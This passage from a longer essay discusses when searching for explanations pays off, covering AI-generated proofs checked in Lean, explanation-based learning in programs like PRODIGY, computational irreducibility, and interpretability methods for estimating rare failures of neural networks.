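In mathematics, the closest equivalent of Deutsch's oracle would be a machine that correctly labelled any given statement true or false. AI systems now produce proofs, which are more informative than such labels. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an AI system had generated, including solutions to two of Paul Erdős's problems about networks of points and lines. According to Quartz (2026), each of the ten problems had been open for at least ten years.

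Checking whether such a proof is correct can take a lot of work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For the ten new results, OpenAI also published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and Quartz reported that these proofs contained no such placeholders.

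Mathematicians still have to check that the Lean version of each statement matches the original problem, because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. It is also hard to judge the system's reliability from the release because, as Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI didn't reveal how many problems the system had tried and failed to solve.

Suppose all ten proofs are correct and prove the right statements. The positions then differ on what mathematicians should still want:

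- On the saved-work view, they should want lemmas and methods that they can use on other problems. A proof that settles one question and helps with nothing else may not be worth the time it takes to learn.
- On the compression view, they should want a shorter proof, or a more general theorem from which several of the results follow.
- On the message view, they should want an account written for readers who know the field, which leaves out the routine steps Lean requires and points out the ideas that are new.
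- On the worldly view, there may be a reason why the result is true, whether or not the proof reveals it. But nothing causes a theorem to be true, so supporters have to say what kind of dependence takes the place of causation.

A proof can meet one of these demands and not another. Lean can check a long list of cases as easily as it can check Dowek's argument about remainders, but readers can learn what will happen with 18 digits only from the argument.

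The way mathematicians treat computer-checked proofs over the next few years could provide some evidence. If they stopped working on a result once a proof had been checked in Lean, that would suggest correctness was most of what they wanted. If they kept looking for better proofs, but only of theorems they use often, that would support the saved-work view. If they also looked for better proofs of results nobody uses, that would suggest they value understanding for its own sake. The four colour theorem is a mixed example, because mathematicians kept simplifying its proof after 1976, but some did so partly because they weren't sure the original was correct. Doubt about correctness is a much weaker reason to rework a proof that has been checked in Lean.

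## When finding an explanation costs more than it saves

On the saved-work view, we put work into finding explanations to save more work later. Some of these efforts will fail to save work overall, because the explanation takes more work to use than it saves, because it takes too long to find, or because no useful explanation exists. Most of the exact results on these failures come from computer science, where researchers can count the steps a program takes.

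### Programs that explain their own solutions

In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence developed *explanation-based learning*, in which a program solves a problem, works out why the solution succeeded, and keeps the reason as a general rule. The rule already follows from the knowledge the program was given, so it adds nothing new about the world, but it is meant to help the program solve later problems faster.

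Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give the example of a program that recognises cups using five rules. Anything stable, liftable and open at the top is a cup. Anything with a flat bottom is stable, anything light and graspable is liftable, anything with a handle is graspable, and anything with an upward-pointing hollow is open at the top. Given a light, red object with a flat bottom, a handle and an upward-pointing hollow, the program uses all five rules to prove that it is a cup. The program then drops the colour, which the proof never uses, and replaces the particular object with a variable. The result is a single rule that anything light with a flat bottom, a handle and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup.

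The savings can be much larger when a program has to search. Suppose a program that plans how to restack blocks has ten possible moves at each step, so there are a million sequences of six moves. If it learns enough to rule out half the moves at each step, only 15,625 sequences are left.

PRODIGY, a planning program that Steven Minton and his colleagues developed, learned rules of this kind. It tried to explain why some choices had failed and why others had succeeded. An example of such a rule is that if the program has to put block A on B and B on C, it should put B on C first, since otherwise it will have to take A off again.

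### Rules that cost more to check than they save

Before it can use a rule, a program has to check whether the rule applies, and it pays for the check even when the answer is no. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, argued that a learned rule is useful only if its total benefits outweigh the total cost of these checks. PRODIGY therefore estimated each rule's utility:

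$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of checking}.$$

The frequency of use is the probability that the rule applies when the program checks it. Suppose a rule takes 15 milliseconds to check, applies in one check out of 20, and saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies. It saves an average of 10 milliseconds per check, which is less than the 15 spent checking, so the program would run faster without it. If the program could simplify the rule's conditions so that each check took 6 milliseconds, the rule would save a net average of 4 milliseconds per check.

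The break-even inequality applies when an agent uses computation once to find an explanation and then saves some on every question. Minton's formula covers computation that has to be repeated. A rule with negative utility never breaks even, and the program's net loss of computation grows with the number of problems.

*Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's book of the same name, describes how Minton tested the program PRODIGY on three kinds of problem: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems. It then solved more problems while measuring how much time each rule took and saved, and finally attempted test problems that tended to get harder. It kept only about 20 percent of its rules. With those, it was two to three times as fast as without learning, close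 to the speedup from hand-written rules.

*Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) gives timings from a separate experiment on Minton's problems. Each set contained about 100 problems, and the program had a limit of 150 seconds per problem.

| Problems | Seconds without rules | Seconds with learned rules | Seconds with human-written rules | Unsolved without rules | Unsolved with learned rules |
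|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 2,182 | 139 | 46 | 12 | 0 |
| Robot and rooms | 4,347 | 292 | 193 | 18 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 4,391 | 1,262 | 948 | 23 | 6 |

The learned rules made the program about 16 times as fast on the block problems, but only about 3.5 times as fast on the scheduling problems. These ratios depend heavily on the time limit. The 12 unsolved block problems account for 1,800 of the 2,182 seconds, and nobody knows how long the program would have needed to solve them.

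Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991), in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, used five invented problems to show how much the time limit can matter. With a limit of one second per problem, learning seems to slow their imaginary program down by 19 percent. With three seconds, it seems to speed the program up by 20 percent, and with enough time to solve everything, by 52 percent. The rules help most with problems the program could not otherwise finish, and a short limit hides that benefit. Etzioni and Etzioni therefore designed tests that treat unfinished problems as cautiously as possible. Most of the speedups in their data were still statistically significant.

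Learning could also slow PRODIGY down. According to Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, the rules PRODIGY learned sometimes made it up to ten times slower. They blamed two simplifications, that PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from a single example and that it ignored how rules affect one another. Suppose two rules each take 60 milliseconds to check, and both steer the program away from the same dead end, which would waste 100 milliseconds. Either rule alone saves 40 milliseconds, but checking both takes 120 milliseconds, which is 20 more than the dead end would have wasted.

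Gratch and DeJong's own program, COMPOSER, measured how much each candidate rule would have saved without letting the rule affect the search, and adopted rules one at a time once the evidence was strong enough. On one set of problems, where PRODIGY's rules had done harm, it adopted none. But collecting this evidence also takes work, because COMPOSER has to check candidate rules before it can benefit from them. An agent can spend so much effort finding out whether an explanation is worth having that the answer is no longer useful. When Gratch and DeJong tried a method with stricter standards of evidence, it adopted no rules within the 100 training problems.

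In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni argued that PRODIGY succeeds when it can find *nonrecursive* explanations, in which no goal depends on another goal of the same kind. Clearing a tower of blocks is recursive, because to clear the bottom block one must first clear the block above it, and so on. Explaining how to clear a tower of five may yield a long rule that applies only to towers of five, so the program would need another rule for towers of six. Gratch and DeJong's results suggest that avoiding recursion isn't enough, since rules that met Etzioni's condition sometimes also slowed the program down.

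Chaudhry and Holder suggest a remedy that takes less work than choosing which rules to keep: the program keeps every rule it learns but stops learning early. In their tests, the time a program took first fell and then rose as it accumulated rules, and it was usually fastest after fewer than five training problems.

Even a rule that is quick to check and gives correct answers can do harm. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, point out that a program which finds an answer in its stored knowledge may miss a better one it would have found by working from scratch. People do this too. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several problems that needed this method, Luchins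 asked for 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The same method works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is easier. Many people who had practised the long method didn't notice the short one.

### Doing all the work in advance

In *knowledge compilation*, a computer rewrites a body of knowledge into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), by Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis, compares many such forms by how much space they take and which questions a computer can answer from them in polynomial time.

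Suppose a car maker offers 40 optional features, arranged in 20 pairs, and every car must have at least one feature from each pair. These rules fit on 20 short lines. They could also be written as a list of every way to choose one feature from each pair, but that list would have 1,048,576 entries.

A *decision diagram* is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time. If it tests both features in a pair before moving to the next pair, it needs only 40 boxes, and a computer can count the about 3.5 billion permitted combinations in a single pass through them. If it tests the first feature in every pair before any of the second ones, it needs 2,097,150 boxes, because it has to keep track of which pairs still need a feature.

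With 20 pairs, a good order avoids the problem, but for some kinds of knowledge no order helps. In 1991 Randal Bryant proved this for multiplication. The number of boxes a flowchart of this kind needs to give the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order it checks their digits in.

Compilation is worthwhile for an agent that will ask many questions and can store the result. But limited memory is one of the reasons agents need explanations, and an agent that can't store the compiled form has to keep the short description and repeat the computation for each question.

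### Searching for an explanation that fits the data

The examples so far assume that the agent can find an explanation. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, studied how hard the search is. They imagined a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who wants to explain how some system behaves, such as a person making choices. She has an error-free list of situations and what the system did in each. She looks for a description, in some fixed scientific language, that fits everything on the list and is no longer than a limit she has set. If no such description exists, she should conclude that.

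The table gives the results for languages that describe only tractable functions. These results are the same whether she wants to know what the system computes or the steps it takes to compute it.

| Limit on length | Can some method always give the right answer? | Can it do so in polynomial time? | Can she check a proposed explanation in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No, for some languages | No, for some languages | Not in general |
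| Some limit | Yes, for every language | No, for some languages | Yes, for every language |

Without a limit on the length of descriptions, it is hard to know when to stop searching. Dr Conjectura could try every description in order of length, and if one fits the data, she will eventually reach it. If none does, she will search for ever, and for some languages no method can recognise every case in which she should give up. With a limit, there are finitely many descriptions to try, so the search always ends. But a limit of 100 bits already allows about twice as many descriptions as there are steps in the search for the setting of the 100-switch lock.

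Rich and colleagues report that the search for an explanation remains intractable even if the explanation has to fit only half of the data.

However, the theorem establishes only that some languages have no polynomial-time method that always succeeds, and other languages may be easy. For example, if Dr Conjectura considers only straight lines, she can find the one that best fits a million points with about two million multiplications and some addition. Even in a hard language, particular sets of data may be easy, because the theorem only rules out fast methods that work every time. The theorem also has to rely on the standard but unproved assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

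Rich and colleagues sometimes describe their results as though they applied to every language. They have reason to think the hard cases matter, because the search remains intractable even for systems with few internal states and simple rules, and human minds are presumably more complicated. But this doesn't establish how often scientists meet the hard cases, and some searches succeed, as Kepler's did.

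It is much easier to check an explanation than to find one, as long as there is a limit on its length. A well-known case from arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that $2^{67} - 1$, which has 21 digits, is not a prime number, but he didn't find its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole announced that

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

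The search reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check the result by long multiplication, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition.

This strengthens the case for sharing explanations, as people could with Carroll's lemma. Even a very long search may be worthwhile if thousands of people can use its result without having to trust the searcher.

But the check only establishes that a description fits the data, so Douglas's rule about barometers and rain could pass it too. It also doesn't help much with negative answers. If a colleague reports that no short explanation exists, others have nothing to test against the data and may have to repeat much of the search to be sure.

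Rich and colleagues conclude that scientists shouldn't expect any fixed procedure to produce explanations, and that a scientific community should tolerate an unlimited variety of approaches. The first conclusion follows for the hard languages, but the second is less certain. Adding searchers doesn't make an intractable problem tractable, since a million machines would still need about 40 million years to try every setting of the lock. Variety helps if different approaches suit different problems. That is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it.

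### Processes that may have no shortcut

Sometimes there may be no shortcut. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram began to call a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can work out what it will do without going through its steps or doing about as much work. Many of his examples are *cellular automata*, of which the Game of Life is one. The simplest have a single row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. There are 256 such rules.

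Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Suppose we start with one black cell and want to know the colour of the cell *k* places to its right after *n* steps. If *n* + *k* is odd, the cell is white. If it is even, we write *n* and (*n* + *k*)/2 in binary. The cell is black if *n* has a 1 in every position where (*n* + *k*)/2 has a 1, and white otherwise. This works because the black cells form the same pattern as the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. When *n* is a million, comparing 20 binary digits can replace about 500 billion cell updates.

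Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated than Rule 90. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. But the column of cells below the starting cell looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that it has no shortcut like the one for Rule 90. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell in that column always takes at least on the order of *n* steps of work. Even if it does, a much faster method could still exist, because the ordinary method takes about $n^2/2$ updates.

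Mathematicians have proved that some processes are irreducible in roughly Wolfram's sense. They have known since the 1960s that no method can predict what every program will do much faster than running it. Matthew Cook later proved that Rule 110, another of the 256, can imitate any computer, and other researchers showed that it can do so efficiently. So no method can always jump ahead under Rule 110 by comparing a few digits, as we can under Rule 90. Wolfram believes, but hasn't proved, that almost every process that isn't obviously simple can also imitate any computer. If he is right, irreducible processes are extremely common.

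Some questions about an irreducible process are still easy to answer. Under Rule 30, the black cells spread by exactly one place in each direction at every step, so we know without calculating the steps that any cell more than a billion places from the start will be white after a billion steps.

In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched more systematically for easy questions of this kind. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and tried to find a simpler rule that the blocks followed. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110 but not Rule 30. In some cases the blocks left out so much detail that little of interest remained to predict. But physicists successfully use a similar approach for gases. They can't follow the roughly 10²² molecules in a litre of air, but they can predict that halving the air's volume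 at the same temperature will roughly double its pressure.

On the saved-work view, looking for a shortcut through an irreducible process wastes effort, and an agent does better to look for coarser questions that take little computation to answer. But the agent usually can't tell in advance whether a process is irreducible, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove there is none. On the worldly view, an irreducible process is as explicable as any other. In an elementary cellular automaton, for example, three cells in the row above determine each cell's colour, and those cells explain the colour whether or not the explanation saves anyone work.

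### Looking for a pattern that has exceptions

Explaining can also slow people's learning when a pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Joseph Jay Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported two experiments, one in which participants learned to sort vehicles into two categories and one in which they learned to sort people. A broad pattern fitted every item for some participants but had exceptions for others, who could get everything right only if they also learned about individual items. The researchers asked some participants to explain why items belonged to their categories, and compared them with others who studied the items without explaining.

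When the pattern had exceptions, the people who explained tended to apply it too widely, including to items it didn't fit.

Suppose a pattern fits eight of ten items. Someone who relies on the pattern alone will always get two wrong, while someone who memorises the items one by one starts more slowly but can eventually get all ten right. It would be best to learn the pattern and the two exceptions, which means remembering three things instead of ten. People who are trying to explain may be slow to do this if they keep looking for a pattern that covers everything.

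The result also helps to show why explaining can improve learning. If explaining helped only because people paid more attention or spent longer on the task, it should have helped with these categories too. The harm is easier to understand if explaining makes people look for broad patterns, as the experiments with robots suggested. But both experiments used made-up categories, so we can't infer from them how often explaining does harm outside the laboratory.

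A pattern with exceptions can still be well worth knowing, even if it causes mistakes at first. English has fewer than 200 common irregular verbs and thousands of regular ones, so someone who learns to add "-ed" and memorises the exceptions has far less to remember than someone who memorises every past tense. Young children go through a stage of saying "goed", often after they have already used "went" correctly. This is the same kind of mistake that Williams and colleagues' participants made, although nobody has asked the children to explain anything.

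### When the search is worth starting

We can add these costs to the break-even inequality. Let *N* be the number of later questions, *q* the share of them to which the explanation applies, and *m* the cost of checking whether it applies. Let *p* be the probability that the search succeeds, and *F* what the search costs whether or not it does. As before, $c_0 - c_1$ is the work the explanation saves each time the agent uses it. On average, the search pays when

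$$p\,N\,\big[\,q\,(c_0 - c_1) - m\,\big] > F.$$

Suppose a search for an explanation takes 1,000 minutes and has a one in four chance of success. If found, the explanation would apply to half of the later questions and save 30 minutes on each of those, but checking whether it applies would take 5 minutes for every question. It would then save an average of 10 minutes per question, or 2.5 minutes after allowing for the chance that the search fails. The search is therefore worth starting if the agent expects more than 400 questions. The table shows how this number changes.

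| Change | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than 400 |
| The chance of success doubles to one in two | More than 200 |
| Checking whether the explanation applies takes no time | More than 266 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | The search never pays |
| Ten people share the cost of the search, and each has as many questions as the others | More than 40 each |

The last row assumes that passing on the explanation takes no time. If each person needed an hour to learn it, they would have to use it on a few more questions to make up for that hour.

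Looking for an explanation is therefore most worthwhile when many similar questions will come up, when it is easy to tell which of them the explanation covers, and when other people can use it too. It also helps to have reason to expect a pattern and to know roughly where to look. Dr Conjectura's search is much more promising if she has good reason to consider only straight lines.

The agent may not know how many questions are coming. Computer scientists illustrate a simple rule for such cases with a skier who has to decide whether to rent or buy skis. The skier should rent until the total rent equals the price of the skis, and then buy. Suppose a search is certain to succeed, takes 1,000 minutes, and saves 10 minutes per question. Under this rule, the agent should answer the first 100 questions the slow way and start the search if another arrives. If there are no more than 100 questions,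 it loses nothing by waiting. If there are more, it spends 1,000 extra minutes on slow answers and 1,000 on the search, which is twice what it would have spent had it known the number of questions at the start.

This guarantee depends on knowing how much work the search will take, which scientists rarely know. They can set a limit on the work and stop when they reach it, or accept the first explanation that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths trace the second idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that it may be rational for a decision-maker with limited time to choose the first satisfactory option instead of looking for the best.

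The skier's rule leaves out another advantage of waiting. Answering early questions the slow way also produces evidence about what to look for, which can make the search shorter or more likely to succeed. Kepler could find the shape of Mars's orbit because Tycho had already spent decades measuring the planet's position.

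## When a learned model needs explaining

For a learned model, such as a neural network, the slow way to answer a question is to run the model and see what it does. Training fitted the model to data, so even its makers start without an explanation of its behaviour. But they can run it on any input as often as they like, which gives them something like Deutsch's oracle for questions about the model itself. They can also read and change every number inside it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. An explanation therefore has to add something to what they can already learn by running and inspecting the model.

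For many questions about a learned model, an explanation adds little. To find out how often a network mistakes dogs for cats, its owner can run it on 10,000 randomly chosen photographs of dogs and count the mistakes. Sampling like this will usually give the error rate to within a percentage point, however large or complicated the network is.

### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a company wants to be 95 percent confident that its model fails less than once in a billion runs. If the model fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, the company needs

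$$(1 - 10^{-9})^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^9.$$

That is three billion runs without a failure, or about 35 days at a thousand runs a second. Even a good model, with a true failure rate of one in two billion, has only about a 22 percent chance of passing this test. And one in a billion isn't very strict, since a service that handles a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day.

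The result holds only for inputs like the ones in the test, and the company has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model. On the saved-work view, an explanation of a model should be most valuable in cases like this, because answering each question without one takes so much work.

### The search for explanations that beat sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has worked on this problem for several years. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), ARC asked how much work it takes to find an explanation. In one example, a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may make the same prediction whether a person will be standing there or someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a smiling face. ARC wanted explanations specific enough to distinguish these two cases.

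ARC conjectured that finding such an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the model. If the explanation is no larger than the model, a computer might search for both in parallel. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and an explanation of why it associates "happy" with "smile" could be as large. No one could read an explanation that long, but a computer might be able to find it, since training already found that many numbers for the model.

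But explanations can be larger than what they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to state, while the reason for some regularity in it might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answered that a pattern can only cause a noticeable regularity if it often appears when the game starts from a random state, so a search that takes about as many steps as the game should also find it. ARC admitted that it had neither a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

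*Competing with sampling* set out the more concrete goal that ARC had by 2025. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are in fact independent. If they tend to hold together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

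ARC generalises the example in its *matching sampling principle*. It claims that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, that lets a suitable method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computing. The method must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure and doesn't extrapolate from test runs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would correct the estimate of 0 only for the hundred inputs it had checked, out of 1,048,576, and put the average at about 0.0001. If the network in fact always outputs 1, ARC expects that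 a short explanation of why exists, and the method needs that explanation to give the right answer.

ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply be the answer. This is the lookup-table problem again, and ARC's solution resembles Dowek's demand for generality. It splits the network's input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. If *M* is the network's output and *G* the estimate, the requirement is

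$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. With enough possible contexts, the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

ARC intends these explanations to be read by a program. They may be as large and as hard to follow as the network, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand them. It hopes to build each one during training, using about as much computing as the training itself. Suppose that is equivalent to a trillion runs of the model, and the explanation reduces the computing needed to answer a question about rare failures from three billion runs to three million. After 334 such questions, the explanation would have saved more computing than it took to build. For a failure rate of one in 10¹⁸, it would do so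 after one question.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's main success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs.

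For a single neuron, this is easy to do without running anything. If its total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to typically get within 1 percent of that. Later layers are harder because their neurons' totals are correlated and not quite normal. ARC's method, which it calls cumulant propagation, therefore summarizes each layer by its *cumulants* (means, variances, covariances and similar statistics for larger groups of neurons) and works out the next layer's summary from them.

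ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the method with sampling.

| | Sampling | ARC's best method |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling the network's width, for the same accuracy | Four times the work | At most about twice the work |
| Arithmetic needed for a given accuracy (width 256, four hidden layers) | Baseline | In some cases less than a hundredth |
| Estimating rare events with the computing that *N* runs would take | Almost useless well below a probability of 1/*N* | In some cases within 30 percent at a hundredth of 1/*N* |

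The last row matters most for rare failures. With the computation needed for a million runs, the method can sometimes give a reasonable estimate of the probability of an event that happens once in a hundred million runs.

The advantage is smaller than the table suggests. In practice, the method often takes longer than sampling because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware, and the computation it needs grows faster as networks get deeper. More importantly, nobody needs to know the average output of a random network. Training creates structure that the method's summaries would miss. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the second step, following what each round of training changes, to be much harder. ARC still needs, among other things, tools that identify structure as training adds it, and a way to handle real inputs, such as what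 people type into a chatbot, which researchers know only through examples. It has also opened a contest for better methods on random networks, with prizes totaling at least $100,000, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

Some evidence from trained networks is less favourable to explanation. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce particular rare words. The best was importance sampling, which picks inputs that are likely to produce the rare word and then corrects for having done so. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this line of work, reports that methods based on the models' internal workings still beat ordinary sampling. So an owner can sometimes greatly reduce the computation that sampling needs without finding an explanation, and an explanation should have to beat the best kind of sampling,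 not just the simplest.

### Proofs about small trained networks

ARC's estimates can be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues looked for guarantees instead. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a list. In the main version, each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. Running a network on every list proves exactly how accurate it is, but the researchers wanted shorter proofs.

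They used *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network's parameters carry out. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. This let the researchers concentrate on lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which has a special role in the network) and one other. They proved that the network can't do worse on any other list than on the worst of these. That leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, not counting how often each number appears. For lists of ten numbers, brute force would take more than 10¹⁸ runs, but there would still be at most 262,144 of these combinations.

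The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, which means they guaranteed less accuracy than the network really had. A more faithful account of how the network worked led to tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was that the networks made many small errors, with no pattern, in carrying out their algorithm. A proof has to allow for the errors all pushing the same way. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1, although if they are unrelated the total is usually no more than about 0.1. ARC presumes that such errors are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, which gives closer estimates but no guarantee.

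Later papers applied the method to networks that do other kinds of arithmetic. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier explanations had left one layer unexplained. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate the area under a curve, much like adding up thin rectangles, and they used this to bound the layer's errors in a number of steps proportional to the layer's size. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 pairs to check. Their proof took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of these networks alone.

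These proofs are not yet very useful for saving work. Saving two thirds of 14,400 runs doesn't justify the researchers' effort, and anyone who only wants to know the average accuracy can estimate it by sampling. The proofs are more useful for testing explanations. Wu and colleagues' failure with the earlier accounts suggests that those accounts left out something important, even though they seemed reasonable.

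### Whether a network has a shorter description

On the compression view, an explanation of a network is a shorter description of it, so a network can be explained only if such a description exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks which do well on new data contain explanations that researchers can extract. The world has regularities, and so do the data collected from it. A network can do well on new data only by learning some of these regularities, and structure forms inside the network as it learns them.

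Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that matches a network's outputs from one that also matches how the network produces them. For example, two programs may both give 5,050 as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds the numbers one at a time, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. A description of the second program predicts the first program's output but is wrong about how the first program works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's, layer by layer.

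A complete copy of the network would pass this test perfectly, so faithfulness isn't enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that explanations must compress in a way that helps people understand, since a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original. They also accept that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They therefore base mechanistic interpretability on a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues tested is a reason for caution, because it generalised to new solar systems without any sensible law of force.

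Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to turn the search for an explanation into a problem that a computer can optimise. They want to divide a network into parts that people can understand separately, in such a way that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and how they connect. Among the descriptions that are faithful enough, they prefer the shortest. The length has two components. One, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the cost of describing the parts and their connections. The other, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the cost of putting the parts into terms the reader understands. If a network *M* can be reorganised into a more compact network *M′* that behaves the same way, the new version gives a more concise explanation when

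$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

Suppose a network names the animal in a picture and its colour, and its layers mix the two tasks so that describing them takes 1,000 bits. If the network can be split into one part for animals and one for colours, at 300 bits each plus 50 for the connections, the description is 350 bits shorter. The explanation improves if putting the new parts into human terms takes fewer than 350 extra bits.

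A computer can measure how long a description is, but how hard it is to understand depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest measuring length with a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people tend to find easy, such as parts with few connections. They prove that if the code tracks what people find easy, anything that shortens the description also makes it easier to understand. The proof can't show whether a particular code does this, because that depends on facts about people.

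Gauderis and colleagues conclude that if a network can't be reorganised in this way, its parts have no simpler interpretation. In practice, a researcher will only know that a search for such a reorganisation has failed, which is weaker evidence because the search may be intractable, as it can be for Dr Conjectura. Gauderis and colleagues also admit that their measure assumes unlimited computing power, which people don't have, and they suggest epiplexity as a possible replacement.

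There may be something worth knowing about a network even if it has no shorter description. For example, the weights of the random networks that ARC studied can't be stated much more briefly than by listing them, but ARC's method can answer some questions about these networks with much less arithmetic than sampling would take. The method relies on the weights being random and doesn't need any pattern in them. Such a network has almost nothing to explain on the compression view, but there is at least a shortcut to find on the saved-work view.

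### What an explanation is worth to its user

On the message view, whether a model needs explaining depends on who is asking. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. Suppose she scores 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for not doing one. She should do the biopsy only if the disease is more likely than not. If an explanation of a model's prediction raises her estimate from 20 to 40 percent, it has no value for this decision, because she still won't do the biopsy. An explanation that correctly raises her estimate from 40 to 60 percent does have value, because it leads her to do a biopsy she would otherwise have wrongly skipped.

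They compare real users with an ideal agent who knows exactly how likely the disease is given everything it can see, and always makes the best choice. Let *R* be the average score the agent achieves with certain information. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R(\text{features, prediction, explanation}) = R(\text{features, prediction}),$$

provided that the explanation is calculated from the features of the case and the model's prediction. The reason is simple: the agent already has everything that went into the explanation, so the explanation can't contain any news.

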